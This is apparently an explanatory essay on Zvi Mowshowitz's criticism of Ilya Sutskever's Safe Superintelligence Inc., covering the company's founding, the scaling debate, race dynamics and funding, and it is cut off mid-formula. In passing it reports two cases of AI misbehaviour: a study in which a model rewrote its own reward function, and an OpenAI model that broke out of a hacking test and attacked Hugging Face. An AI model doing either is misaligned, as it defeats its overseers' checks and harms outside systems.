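# Zvi Mowshowitz on Ilya Sutskever and Safe Superintelligence Inc.

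## Who Mowshowitz and Sutskever are, and how the company came about

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company that Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded in June 2024. Its one aim is to build a safe superintelligence, and its founders announced that they would sell nothing before they had one. Sutskever had been chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until a month earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has been objecting since the day after the announcement.

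Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system roughly as capable as a person in all areas. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour what its makers, or humanity, would want. This is hard because developers don't write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They choose a way of scoring its output, run it on many examples and let an automatic procedure adjust it towards whatever scores well, which may differ from what they intended. In a chatbot the difference is mostly a nuisance, but both men think that in a superintelligence it could harm humanity as a whole.

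### Mowshowitz and his newsletter

Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally before he became a commentator on AI. His newsletter, "Don't Worry About the Vase", has more than 33,000 subscribers, according to the profile site YesPress, and had published at least 163 weekly AI roundups by April 2026. He writes five or more long posts a week, according to the notes for *Pick Your Poison* (2026), an episode of Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

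In a typical roundup, Mowshowitz sorts the week's news under about two dozen headings. He quotes people, often at length, and responds directly underneath, so readers can check his responses against the originals. In *AI #69*, from June 2024, he covered OpenAI's appointment of Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board. He quoted the company's announcement, then people who saw the appointment as a surveillance plot and others who saw it as overdue attention to security. He concluded that it was mostly good news because OpenAI badly needed better security. He treated SSI's founding statement the same way in that issue, putting his questions between the quotations. The method depends on having something to quote, however, and that statement fits on one page.

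Mowshowitz is generally pessimistic about AI. In August 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that "with even moderate prudence" things would probably go extraordinarily well. Mowshowitz disagreed the next day, in the conversation with Labenz. He thinks good odds would require far more than moderate prudence. Even if developers got nearly everything right, he thinks the chance of a bad outcome would remain large without a kind of international cooperation the world has hardly seen. YesPress reports that he puts the chance of AI leading to catastrophe at 60–70%. That figure is secondhand, but it is consistent with what he said in August.

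Part of the reasoning is arithmetic. David Dalrymple, a British-funded safety researcher known as Davidad, had cut his own estimate of doom from around 70% to under 5%. His theory was that training models on written principles makes them good, and that customers will push developers towards that method. Mowshowitz replied that a 95% chance of alignment would put a floor of 5% under the chance of doom and would not settle where above the floor it lies. If misalignment is always fatal, and *q* is the chance that humans lose out even though alignment works, then

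$$P(\text{doom}) = 0.05 + 0.95q.$$

If *q* is one in five, for instance, the total is 24%. Mowshowitz thinks *q* is far from zero, because superintelligences that faithfully do what their owners mean would still compete for resources, and could outcompete and disempower people.

He also doubts that present methods come close to 95%. He gave one reason in *AI #69*, where he discussed an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, from flattering users about their politics to rewriting the model's own reward function. In rare cases the model did rewrite its reward function, which a model without training on the earlier tasks never did. Mowshowitz inferred that a sufficiently capable model will find and use any systematic mistake its evaluators make. He doesn't expect confinement to solve the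 problem either, because restrictions work best on the systems that were already least dangerous, so early success with them proves little.

By August 2026 he had a case from outside the laboratory, in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test of its hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He was less interested in how far it got than in the fact that it tried. Such cases show that training can go wrong in the way he describes. How often it would go wrong in a superintelligence is still a matter of judgement, and Dalrymple judges it very differently.

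### Sutskever at OpenAI

Sutskever made his name with AlexNet, a neural network he developed in 2012 with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and AlexNet could label photographs accurately. In *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, Hetzner (2024) calls it the field's Big Bang. In 2015 Sutskever became research director of the newly founded OpenAI. Elon Musk had helped recruit him, and the contest for him was a large part of why Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page stopped being friends, according to Fortune (2023).

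OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but the cost of scaling led it to change its structure. Scaling means improving AI by using known methods with more computing power, more data and larger models. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recalled in 2024 that he and Sutskever had realised that building supercomputers would take far more capital than anyone had imagined, and that they had proposed a for-profit structure to raise it. Under the arrangement, investors could earn a capped return while the nonprofit's board kept control. Sutskever, who later promised to insulate SSI from commercial pressure, had therefore helped expose OpenAI to it.

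Other laboratories were scaling too. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, described OpenAI and its competitors as racing to build the most capable and autonomous systems they could. A race here means competition in which each laboratory moves faster and takes less care because others might get there first. This can happen even if none of them means harm, as long as each believes the others will not wait.

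In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than its makers. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In an interview that month, Sutskever compared controlling a superintelligent system to keeping a nuclear reactor from melting down. *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* transcribes the interview with comments.

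Four months later, on 17 November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, joined three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, in dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Brockman, who chaired the board, opposed the dismissal. By 20 November Sutskever was writing that he deeply regretted his part. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he was threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within the week.

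Sutskever's own testimony suggests that the board fired Altman mainly over his conduct, not over a safety dispute that SSI was then founded to continue. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told a Californian court in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and of Altman setting executives against one another. The resulting document ran to 52 pages. Mowshowitz discussed an earlier round of the testimony in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2025) and concluded, as he had at the time, that the firing was "mostly not a fight over AI safety". He thought Sutskever had good reasons to act but then lost his nerve and refused to tell the staff or the public what those reasons were.

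Safety did play some part in the dispute. Sutskever also testified that Altman's conduct did not serve any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI. Hinton told Bloomberg in June 2024 that people like Sutskever had wanted significant resources spent on safety, while people like Altman had not. This disagreement over resources can help explain why Sutskever left, even if it does not explain why he voted to dismiss Altman.

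### How Mowshowitz read the departure

On 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and that his next project was "very personally meaningful" to him. Leike, who resigned the same week, wrote much more bluntly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

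Mowshowitz gave his interpretation within days, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*. He gave most weight to OpenAI's broken promise about computing power. The Superalignment team had repeatedly asked for a fraction of its promised 20% and been refused. The promise was modest to start with, since it covered only 20% of what OpenAI had in mid-2023, and Mowshowitz expected the company to have ten times as much computing power within two years. The whole allotment would then be about 2% of the total. He argued that a company that expected to need a solution in four years would not behave like this.

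Mowshowitz thought Sutskever and Leike had seen a product company with a culture hostile to safety work. People online had been asking since November what Sutskever had seen, often suggesting a frightening breakthrough, but Mowshowitz reasoned that the two men would have said so if they had feared something imminent. He allowed that Altman might still repair matters with new commitments or new people. Until then, he would assume that OpenAI was in practice an ordinary fast-moving start-up that did not take safety seriously. He was not reassured that the company had handed long-term safety to John Schulman, a co-founder whose job had been controlling how current models behaved. He called relying on that sort of work to control an AGI "basically a pipe dream".

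This reading rests much more on Leike's words than on Sutskever's, since Sutskever had publicly said nothing against the company. But his silence is weak evidence that he was content, because OpenAI was then making departing staff sign agreements never to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. Mowshowitz conceded that month that the two exits, taken alone, might have been personal fallout from the board fight, or that Sutskever might have had an exciting project to go to. He was persuaded by the pattern of departures, with at least seven safety staff gone in six months. Part of his evidence was a chatbot's ranking of important safety staff, 70% of whom had left. When one of his readers repeated this for staff who worked on capabilities, 60% had left. Both figures are rough, but the comparison makes the safety departures look much less unusual. The complaint about computing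 power does not depend on whether those departures were unusual.

Mowshowitz told Labenz that Sutskever "cares deeply" about the dangers and understands how much is at stake, but that his ideas about alignment had always struck him as fuzzy, the kind that would fail when applied to the real problem. He thought Leike's ideas would probably fail too, though Leike seemed to him better grounded. Sutskever's reputation for trying as many approaches as it takes, and discarding whatever he thought he knew, had given Mowshowitz some hope for the pair. He thought that with plenty of resources and four years, they would at least discover some ways *not* to align an AI, and could then try again. He admitted that he had no better suggestion.

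### The founding of SSI

The project was a company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever announced on 19 June 2024 together with Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, and Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They wrote on its website that it had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, where they said they had deep roots and could recruit.

Mowshowitz's opinion of Sutskever did not change. In *AI #69*, he credited him with "the best of intentions" but accused him of doing "The Worst Possible Thing" by starting another company to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz wrote that he was disappointed but not angry.

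Judging by their public statements, neither man doubts the other's sincerity or the size of the danger, so their dispute is about SSI's plan. Can a small company reach superintelligence without releasing anything along the way? If so, does having no products keep it out of the race, or is it just another competitor? And does SSI have any method for making superintelligence safe, beyond the intention to find one?

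## Sutskever's plan, and whether it can reach superintelligence

In June 2024 Safe Superintelligence announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders called this direct route a straight shot. They wanted a "lean, cracked team" of engineers and researchers to work on nothing else, without the distraction of product cycles or much management. They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. They expected to need "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs" but did not describe any.

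Sutskever explained more of his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. The strongest version of his argument is that the large laboratories are all improving the same recipe, that this recipe lacks something important, and that a small group can look for the missing part without spending most of its money on serving customers.

In November 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's POV*, Mowshowitz said he was "reasonably skeptical" that SSI's direct method would reach superintelligence, but he couldn't rule it out. In December 2025, he went through the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's second interview with Ilya Sutskever* and agreed with more of it than his earlier criticism of SSI might suggest.

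### Research and scaling

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into periods. From about 2012 to 2020, researchers tinkered and looked for interesting results, and he calls this an age of research. Then came the language model GPT-3 and the discovery of scaling laws, which relate the resources that go into training to the errors a model makes in predicting text. For computing power *C* and prediction error *L*, such a law has roughly the form

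$$L(C) \approx a\,C^{-b}.$$

If *b* were 0.05, for example, a hundred times the computing power would cut the error by about a fifth. The law does not predict which new abilities would come with that reduction.

Companies loved scaling pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It made investment predictable because more chips and more text reliably gave a better model, whereas money spent on research may produce nothing. In Sutskever's view, this led everyone to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas".

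Sutskever thinks this age of scaling ended around 2025, partly because the supply of text is finite. Labs have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. He had gathered from Twitter that they now use more computing power for this than for pre-training, although the model learns rather little from each long attempt. He doesn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thinks AI is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

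Sutskever dates the age of scaling loosely. In an earlier version of the idea, which Mowshowitz relayed in November 2024, it was the 2010s. Mowshowitz already accepted the main point then, saying that the returns from scaling everything up by orders of magnitude were declining. A year later he still agreed that laboratories would waste their money if they only enlarged pre-training.

Mowshowitz doubts that the laboratories ever stopped doing research in the background, and he finds it odd that people who say AI needs a new idea tend to talk as if there will never be another one. Sutskever predicts that current work "will go some distance and then peter out". Mowshowitz replies that a forecast of current work should include the innovations laboratories normally find along the way, even though many of them are individually unlikely to succeed. He thinks progress could still stall, but he calls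 a long stall "a large underdog". Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the current approach. If it means today's methods without further innovations, both men expect diminishing returns.

### Why models learn worse than people

Sutskever thinks the missing part is generalisation, or how well a system handles situations unlike those it was trained on. He describes asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When told about the second bug, it apologises again and brings back the first. He finds it hard to see how a system that does this can also score so well on difficult tests.

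Sutskever's explanation compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. He suspects that laboratories make this worse by designing training tasks that resemble the public tests they want to look good on.

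Sutskever accepts that people learn to see and move quickly because evolution has prepared them. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had seen little of the world. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and evolution had no time to prepare them for those. He concludes that people must have a better general method of learning. He thinks machines can have one too, since brains do, unless neurons turn out to do much more computation than researchers suppose.

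Mowshowitz agrees with Sutskever that humans have a very strong general ability to learn, along with specialised preparation in some areas. He also agrees that current training methods are primitive and waste data, and that models are less useful than their test scores suggest. But he thinks the gap between humans and models is smaller than Sutskever claims. He argues that people take in much richer data than text, so counting words understates how much a child has to learn from. He also thinks language models learn some things better than most observers realise, and that humans are less robust than some people claim, writing, "Humans do not actually generalize all that well."

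Neither Sutskever nor Mowshowitz offers a remedy that anyone could check. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions on how to fix the problem but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. Mowshowitz also declined to propose one, writing that he doesn't do "$100m/year jobs for free". The argument from human learning makes it plausible that a better method exists, but it gives no reason to think that SSI has it.

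### Value functions and emotions

Sutskever did discuss one technical idea openly. In reinforcement learning as laboratories usually practise it, a model may take many thousands of steps towards a solution before the grader looks at the result. The training procedure then applies that single score to every step, and the model learns nothing until the end. A value function is an estimate, made along the way, of how well the attempt will turn out. For a situation *s* and a final score *R*, it is the expected score from that point on:

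$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s].$$

A step from $s$ to $s'$ can then receive credit or blame immediately, according to the change $V(s') - V(s)$. Chess players who lose a piece know at once that they have blundered. Similarly, a model that abandons a line of proof after a thousand steps could learn immediately not to try it again.

Sutskever thinks evolution may have built emotions into the human value function. He infers this from the case of a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man spoke well, solved puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever also thinks that emotions' simplicity helps them work in a world very unlike the one in which they evolved. They sometimes fail, as hunger does where food is plentiful.

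Patel objected, citing a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that a model may struggle to learn such estimates because long chains of reasoning can branch in so many ways. Sutskever answered that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. Mowshowitz thought the comparison with emotions made sense but noted that an emotion carries more information than a single number and can draw attention to something a person has missed.

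Better value functions are an example of the kind of idea Sutskever is looking for, one that is inspired by the brain and gets more learning out of the same computing power. But they would not complete his plan. He said a laboratory could do the same things without them, only more slowly.

### A student who learns on the job

Sutskever also wants to change how people picture superintelligence. He argues that the term AGI caught on as a reaction to narrow programs such as chess computers, and that pre-training then led people to imagine a finished mind that can already do every job. Humans don't meet that standard, since they start with a foundation of skills and learn most of what they need as they go. He hopes to build something more like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". Its owners would send it out to work as a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn by trial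 and error.

This requires continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after it is in use. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), an article about a rumoured SSI model with that ability, explains why existing models lack it. A chatbot holds a new document in a temporary window of text, which disappears when the conversation ends. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, do not change.

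At first, such a student would know less than an expert in any given field. Patel described how many copies could each learn a different job and then merge what they had learned, which people cannot do. The combined system might surpass humans at nearly everything even if it never improved its own design. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible in that case but would not say how rapid.

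Mowshowitz doesn't think continual learning is necessary, because developers can store new knowledge outside the model and supply it when needed. He also doesn't consider the student a modest goal. In the same post, replying to an essay by Patel, he argued that an AI that learned as efficiently as a human would have so many other advantages that it would already be a superintelligence. He expected it to set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. On his view, rivals could reach superintelligence without solving the problem SSI is working on, and if SSI did solve it, there might be no long apprenticeship.

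Sutskever said a system that learns as well as a human might arrive in "5 to 20" years, which means between 2030 and 2045. Mowshowitz didn't dispute the range. He considers forecasts of under ten years and of ten to twenty years reasonable, provided that people who favour the later dates still give the earlier ones some weight. One reader commented under his post that the range also suits SSI's fundraising, since a start-up could not catch the leaders in less time and investors would not wait much longer. That motive is worth keeping in mind, but it doesn't make the forecast right or wrong.

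### Whether $3 billion is enough

Patel asked how SSI, with less computing power than its rivals, would know which of 50 ideas was the next great advance and which would stop working at larger scale. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that other companies had raised much more but had earmarked a lot of it for inference, which means running finished models for customers. They also had to pay engineers and salespeople and assign researchers to product features. Once you subtract all this, he said, the difference in what is left for research becomes "a lot smaller".

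He added that testing good ideas has often taken little computing power. He and his colleagues built AlexNet on two graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. No single experiment for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He roughly estimated that two modern chips could match those 64 from 2017.

Patel replied that OpenAI, by public estimates, was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. That figure already excludes inference, so Sutskever's largest subtraction doesn't reduce it. Sutskever fell back on the argument that OpenAI splits the money among many projects and kinds of data.

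How much splitting would it take? Suppose SSI spread its $3 billion evenly over five years, the short end of Sutskever's forecast, and spent all of it on experiments. It would have $0.6 billion a year against about $5.5 billion:

$$\frac{0.6}{5.5} \approx 0.11.$$

OpenAI could then match SSI by spending about a ninth of its experimental budget on comparable long-range research. Over twenty years, the necessary share would fall below 3%. These assumptions favor SSI, which also has salaries to pay. So the argument works only if OpenAI spends nearly all of that budget on other work, or if SSI chooses its experiments much better.

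Mowshowitz gave Sutskever some credit, because he thinks OpenAI's experiments now largely serve its products and what it learns from them transfers only inefficiently to superintelligence. But he pointed out that some techniques aren't worth trying without massive scale, and a small laboratory would never find those. Sutskever's examples, AlexNet and the transformer, don't answer this objection because he chose them as ideas that worked at small scale.

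Sutskever claimed only that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others that its idea was right, not that it had enough to build a superintelligence. He accepted that the transformer won people over as they tested it at increasingly large scales, and that the best possible system benefits from much more computing power. By July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), SSI had raised more than $7 billion and made a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia for roughly ten times its previous computing power. Sutskever said the company had research "worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with testing an idea cheaply and then scaling it up, but it also means the plan was always going to cost more than $3 billion.

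That leaves his judgement in choosing experiments, for which he has an unusually good record. He told Patel that he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right inspiration from the brain. Early researchers, for instance, were right to copy its neurons and ignore its folds. When an idea shows enough of these qualities, he forms what he calls a "top-down belief", which keeps him going when experiments contradict him, because the fault may only be a bug. Mowshowitz quoted this answer in full and said his own research taste was substantially different. Such a belief can also keep a researcher attached to a wrong idea. Outsiders have little chance to notice if this happens at SSI, which had released no notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE.

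Sutskever did tell Patel that SSI had made "quite good progress" over the previous year. Patel asked why, then, Daniel Gross, SSI's co-founder and chief executive, had left for Meta. Sutskever explained that Meta had offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. He had refused, Gross had "in some sense said yes", and nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. Mowshowitz loved Sutskever's phrasing. The answer explains Gross's departure well, but it doesn't clarify how the research is going.

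### What progress in 2026 shows

Sutskever told Patel that the current approach would continue to improve for a while, and that even companies that had stalled might earn "stupendous revenue". When Patel asked what a stall would look like, Sutskever said mainly that the companies would all look very similar. Other laboratories' models improved greatly in 2026, especially in mathematics and programming, where they now do original work. This progress counts against a forecast that the current approach was about to stop working, but Sutskever's forecast is so loose that it is hard to say what result would refute it.

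The gains also don't show how much scaling can do alone, because laboratories change their methods and their scale at the same time, roughly as Mowshowitz expected. Reinforcement learning works especially well in mathematics and programming, where computers can check many answers automatically, and a model that resembled the student with 10,000 hours of practice would do very well in both. Original results are harder to explain by practice, because nobody can rehearse a problem that has no known solution. Better evidence about generalisation would come from testing models on unfamiliar work that no program can grade, and from measuring how many examples they need to do it reliably.

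Even if scaling has the limit Sutskever describes, SSI still has to get past it before its rivals do. They employ researchers too, and if a rival finds the missing idea first, it will have far more computing power than SSI to apply to it.

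## Whether a laboratory without products stays out of the race

Sutskever expects the other laboratories to go on competing, but he founded SSI on the idea that it wouldn't have to compete with them. He and his co-founders wrote in June 2024 that their business model insulated safety and progress from "short-term commercial pressures", so that SSI could "scale in peace". He said at the time that the company would work only on superintelligence until it had built one, and that this would keep it from being "stuck in a competitive rat race".

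In November 2025 Sutskever explained to Patel that the market forces companies into difficult trade-offs, whereas a company that sells nothing can concentrate on research and "come out only when we are ready, and not before". He wanted to escape the kind of trade-off Leike described when he complained about OpenAI's "shiny products".

All this concerns the pressure on SSI. How much pressure SSI puts on everyone else is a separate question, because a laboratory could make its rivals hurry without hurrying itself.

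### Mowshowitz's objection to another laboratory

In *AI #69*, where Mowshowitz called the founding of SSI "The Worst Possible Thing", he supposed that having a small team and zero products was "an improvement", but he didn't think the same of putting "safe" in the name. Gross had said that raising capital would not be one of SSI's problems, and Mowshowitz agreed that such a team very plausibly didn't need a product.

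Mowshowitz introduced the news with someone else's joke about the history of such companies. In the joke, a group of OpenAI employees worry in 2021 that the company isn't focused enough on safe AGI, so they leave and start a laboratory (Anthropic). In 2023 an OpenAI co-founder (Musk) has the same worry and starts another (xAI). In 2024 Sutskever announces a new company.

Each of these founders could reasonably argue that if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it had better be someone careful. But everyone who acts on this argument adds a laboratory, which makes the race more crowded and gives the next worried person even more reason to join it.

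Anthropic is the most successful example. In a later episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz and Labenz agreed that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still "live players" in AI, with Anthropic probably slightly ahead. So a laboratory whose founders left OpenAI over safety may now be leading the race. Supporters of SSI's plan can fairly answer that the goal is to have a careful laboratory in the lead. But Anthropic's success hasn't ended the race, and its rivals now have one more strong competitor to keep up with.

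Mowshowitz did not explain in that post how a company with no customers would speed up the others. One obvious way is by bidding for the same researchers and chips. Rivals could also learn from its advances. Sutskever told Patel that in the past, when one company produced an advance, the others would scramble until they had something similar. If a laboratory releases a system that learns in a new way, he said, competitors won't know how it works, but they will know that "something different is possible". A laboratory without products can withhold that information only until it has something to show. In *AI #69* Mowshowitz also passed on, as sadly true, a reminder from the safety researcher Andrew Critch that all safety research risks hastening AGI. The risk is greater for a company that plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible.

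A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose one laboratory reaches superintelligence first and everything depends on whether its system is safe. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if an existing laboratory wins, and $p_S$ the chance if SSI wins. Let *s* be the chance that SSI does win, and δ the amount by which its presence raises *p*, because the others hurry. Founding SSI then lowers the overall risk only if

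$$s\,(p - p_S) > (1 - s)\,\delta.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that SSI has a 5% chance of winning and that its winning would cut the risk of disaster from 40% to 20%. Its expected benefit is then a one-point reduction in risk, and the company does net harm if it adds slightly more than one point to the risk of disaster if another lab wins.

Good intentions can't settle the question, because SSI probably won't win, and in that case any hurry it caused would matter but its care would not. A company with little chance of winning may not cause much hurry, though. Sutskever also thinks several superintelligences will most likely appear at roughly the same time, in which case SSI could matter without coming first.

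### What silence does to rivals

When SSI announced itself, one online commenter liked its rule against early products, without endorsing the company as a whole. The commenter thought the rule would lessen SSI's effect on the race, since rivals would have no releases to respond to. It would also free researchers to study the safety of superintelligence itself, instead of shallow ways of controlling what current models write. The commenter wished every laboratory had the same policy.

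The rule frees up time for SSI's researchers, but they could spend all of it on capabilities, and outsiders couldn't tell because the company publishes so little.

Another commenter replied that rivals might become more paranoid that SSI was ahead of them, but thought the original point was probably more correct. The worry makes sense because competitors can't test a product to see roughly how far along SSI is. They have to guess, and a laboratory that is afraid of losing will tend to guess high. SSI can equally well be silent because it lacks results, and one sceptic suspected that it had no great ideas its competitors lacked.

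Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution in November 2024 that SSI was "deliberately opaque", but he doesn't object to all secrecy. In *AI #69* he had defended laboratories that keep valuable methods to themselves, asking why Google DeepMind would tell OpenAI how it got its models to handle longer texts. He doesn't seem to think that fear of SSI is driving the leaders, since his list of live players had only three names. If he is right about that, both *s* and δ are small, and SSI has made little difference to the race so far in either direction.

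### Sutskever's second thoughts

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw a lot of merit in avoiding day-to-day competition, but gave two reasons why the company might release something earlier.

One, which he called "pragmatic", was that it might take a long time to reach superintelligence. He didn't elaborate, but at the far end of his forecast SSI would have to operate without revenue until 2045. Patel also asked how the company would make money, and Sutskever said it was focusing on research and the answer would "reveal itself". He wasn't contradicting the founders' promise, which was to insulate the company only from *short-term* commercial pressures, but that insulation can last only as long as the investors remain patient.

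Sutskever's other reason was that people need to see powerful AI at work. He said an essay about what AI will do may be interesting, but watching an AI do it is "incomparable". Over the previous year he had come to care more about releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", which he said might change SSI's plans. He thinks that even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will become. He expects that once it feels powerful, governments and the public will want to do something, and the companies will become much more paranoid about safety.

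Patel also argued that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He couldn't think of a technology that engineers had made safe mainly by thinking about it. Sutskever replied that SSI would release its system gradually even after a straight shot, and that the only question was what to release first. This doesn't fully answer Patel. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because each crash did limited damage, but if SSI's first release is already a superintelligence, the damage from its early failures may not be limited.

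Mowshowitz had given a reason to doubt the value of demonstrations well before this interview. In *AI #69* he relayed a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky expected that within a couple of years people would say the pessimists had predicted death but the world had got amazing personal assistants instead. He said the pessimists had actually predicted that the assistants would come before the deaths. Mowshowitz commented that people make this mistake constantly. On this view, a useful early product from SSI might only reassure people.

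Events in 2026 fit somewhat better with Sutskever's prediction that fierce competitors would begin to cooperate on safety as AI became visibly more powerful. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) described another rise in computer failures, many of which involved AI overloading systems or companies rushing to patch them. He wrote that you could see why more and more people were realising how quickly things were escalating. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and five other companies were joining the US government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. This joint statement is a modest step towards the cooperation Sutskever predicted.

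However, the public learned all this from other companies' AI. Sutskever wants the public to see what is possible, but SSI would add to the demonstration only if its system could do something the others couldn't. He can't show the public such a system without also showing his competitors, who would learn the most from that kind of release.

### Investors, suppliers and a rival's offer

Gross was right about raising capital. According to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Wall Street Journal, SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025, still without any sales, it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, more than six times the earlier figure.

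The best evidence that the insulation worked is Sutskever's refusal to sell the company to Meta. Founders who badly need money find such offers hard to turn down. But it did not protect SSI from losing people to a competitor. Gross, a co-founder, left for Meta, and the move brought him what Sutskever called "a lot of near-term liquidity". He may have revealed nothing about SSI's research, but people who leave a company can take its knowledge to a competitor even if the company sells nothing.

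SSI was also never as separate from the other laboratories as the phrase "scale in peace" suggests. Nvidia and Alphabet, which owns Google, both invested in the 2025 round, and Google agreed to supply SSI with large numbers of its own AI chips. SSI was doing most of its research on hardware from a direct competitor whose parent company was a shareholder. This gave a rival possible influence over SSI that had nothing to do with customers, though it doesn't mean Google interfered.

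In July 2026 SSI and Nvidia announced that Nvidia had made a substantial investment in SSI after a rare look at SSI's research, but they didn't disclose the sum. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) puts it at $5 billion. That may be a little high, because Globes gives SSI's total funding as $7 billion, and subtracting the earlier rounds leaves about $4 billion. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI expects a tenfold increase in its computing power within 12 months.

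Mowshowitz sees the deal partly as a way for Nvidia to pull a prominent laboratory away from Google's chips. So chipmakers were competing over SSI even though it had nothing to sell. Nvidia had made a similar agreement in March with Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, which released its first model in July.

The deal probably also gave other laboratories new reason to believe that Sutskever had an idea, though they still didn't know what it was. Nvidia had seen some of the research that he called worth scaling up, and it backed him with a large investment. Sutskever had told Patel that he saw SSI as "a voice and a participant", and by the summer of 2026 this described the company better than calling it a laboratory working in peace.

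### The reported first model

In early August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia's $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever*, repeated the claim but noted that the company had not yet released a model. On 25 August, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model or its maker.

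机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese article published the next day, connected his post with SSI, partly because Andreessen Horowitz is one of SSI's investors. The article also relayed a rumour, which its poster described as unverified, that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. The rumour matches what Sutskever says he wants to build, but anyone who had heard the Patel interview could have made the same guess. Globes said only that SSI "could be" about to unveil something.

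SSI had not released a model when these articles appeared in late August, and whether it released one between then and December is unconfirmed. On 19 November, Mowshowitz opened *AI #195* with new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and mentioned none from SSI. On 3 December, in *AI #197*, he called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. These posts make a major SSI release in late November unlikely, but they are weak evidence about September or October.

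If Casado did mean SSI's model, one of SSI's own backers was building up excitement for a launch, as is common in the industry SSI wanted to keep at a distance. Releasing a model short of superintelligence would draw SSI further into the race, because rivals could test the model and try to match it, and customers could compare it with the rivals' models. It would also end SSI's lack of products, which Mowshowitz had counted as an improvement.

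## Whether the company has a way to make superintelligence safe

A laboratory could reach superintelligence without selling anything or rushing, and still have no way to make it safe. Sutskever takes that danger seriously. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

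When Sutskever founded SSI, he said its system would be "safe like nuclear safety" as opposed to "trust and safety", the term internet companies use for their work on abuse and offensive posts. At the most basic level, he said, a safe superintelligence should not harm humanity on a large scale. After that, he would like it to be a force for good and perhaps to act on the values behind liberal democracy, such as liberty and democracy. This order suggests that preventing harm comes first, but he didn't say how much liberty a system could take away to prevent it.

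### What it would take to keep safety ahead

The founders also promised that safety would stay ahead of capabilities. Let $K(t)$ be the capability of SSI's best system at time *t*, and $S(t)$ the highest capability at which its safety methods still work. The promise is then that

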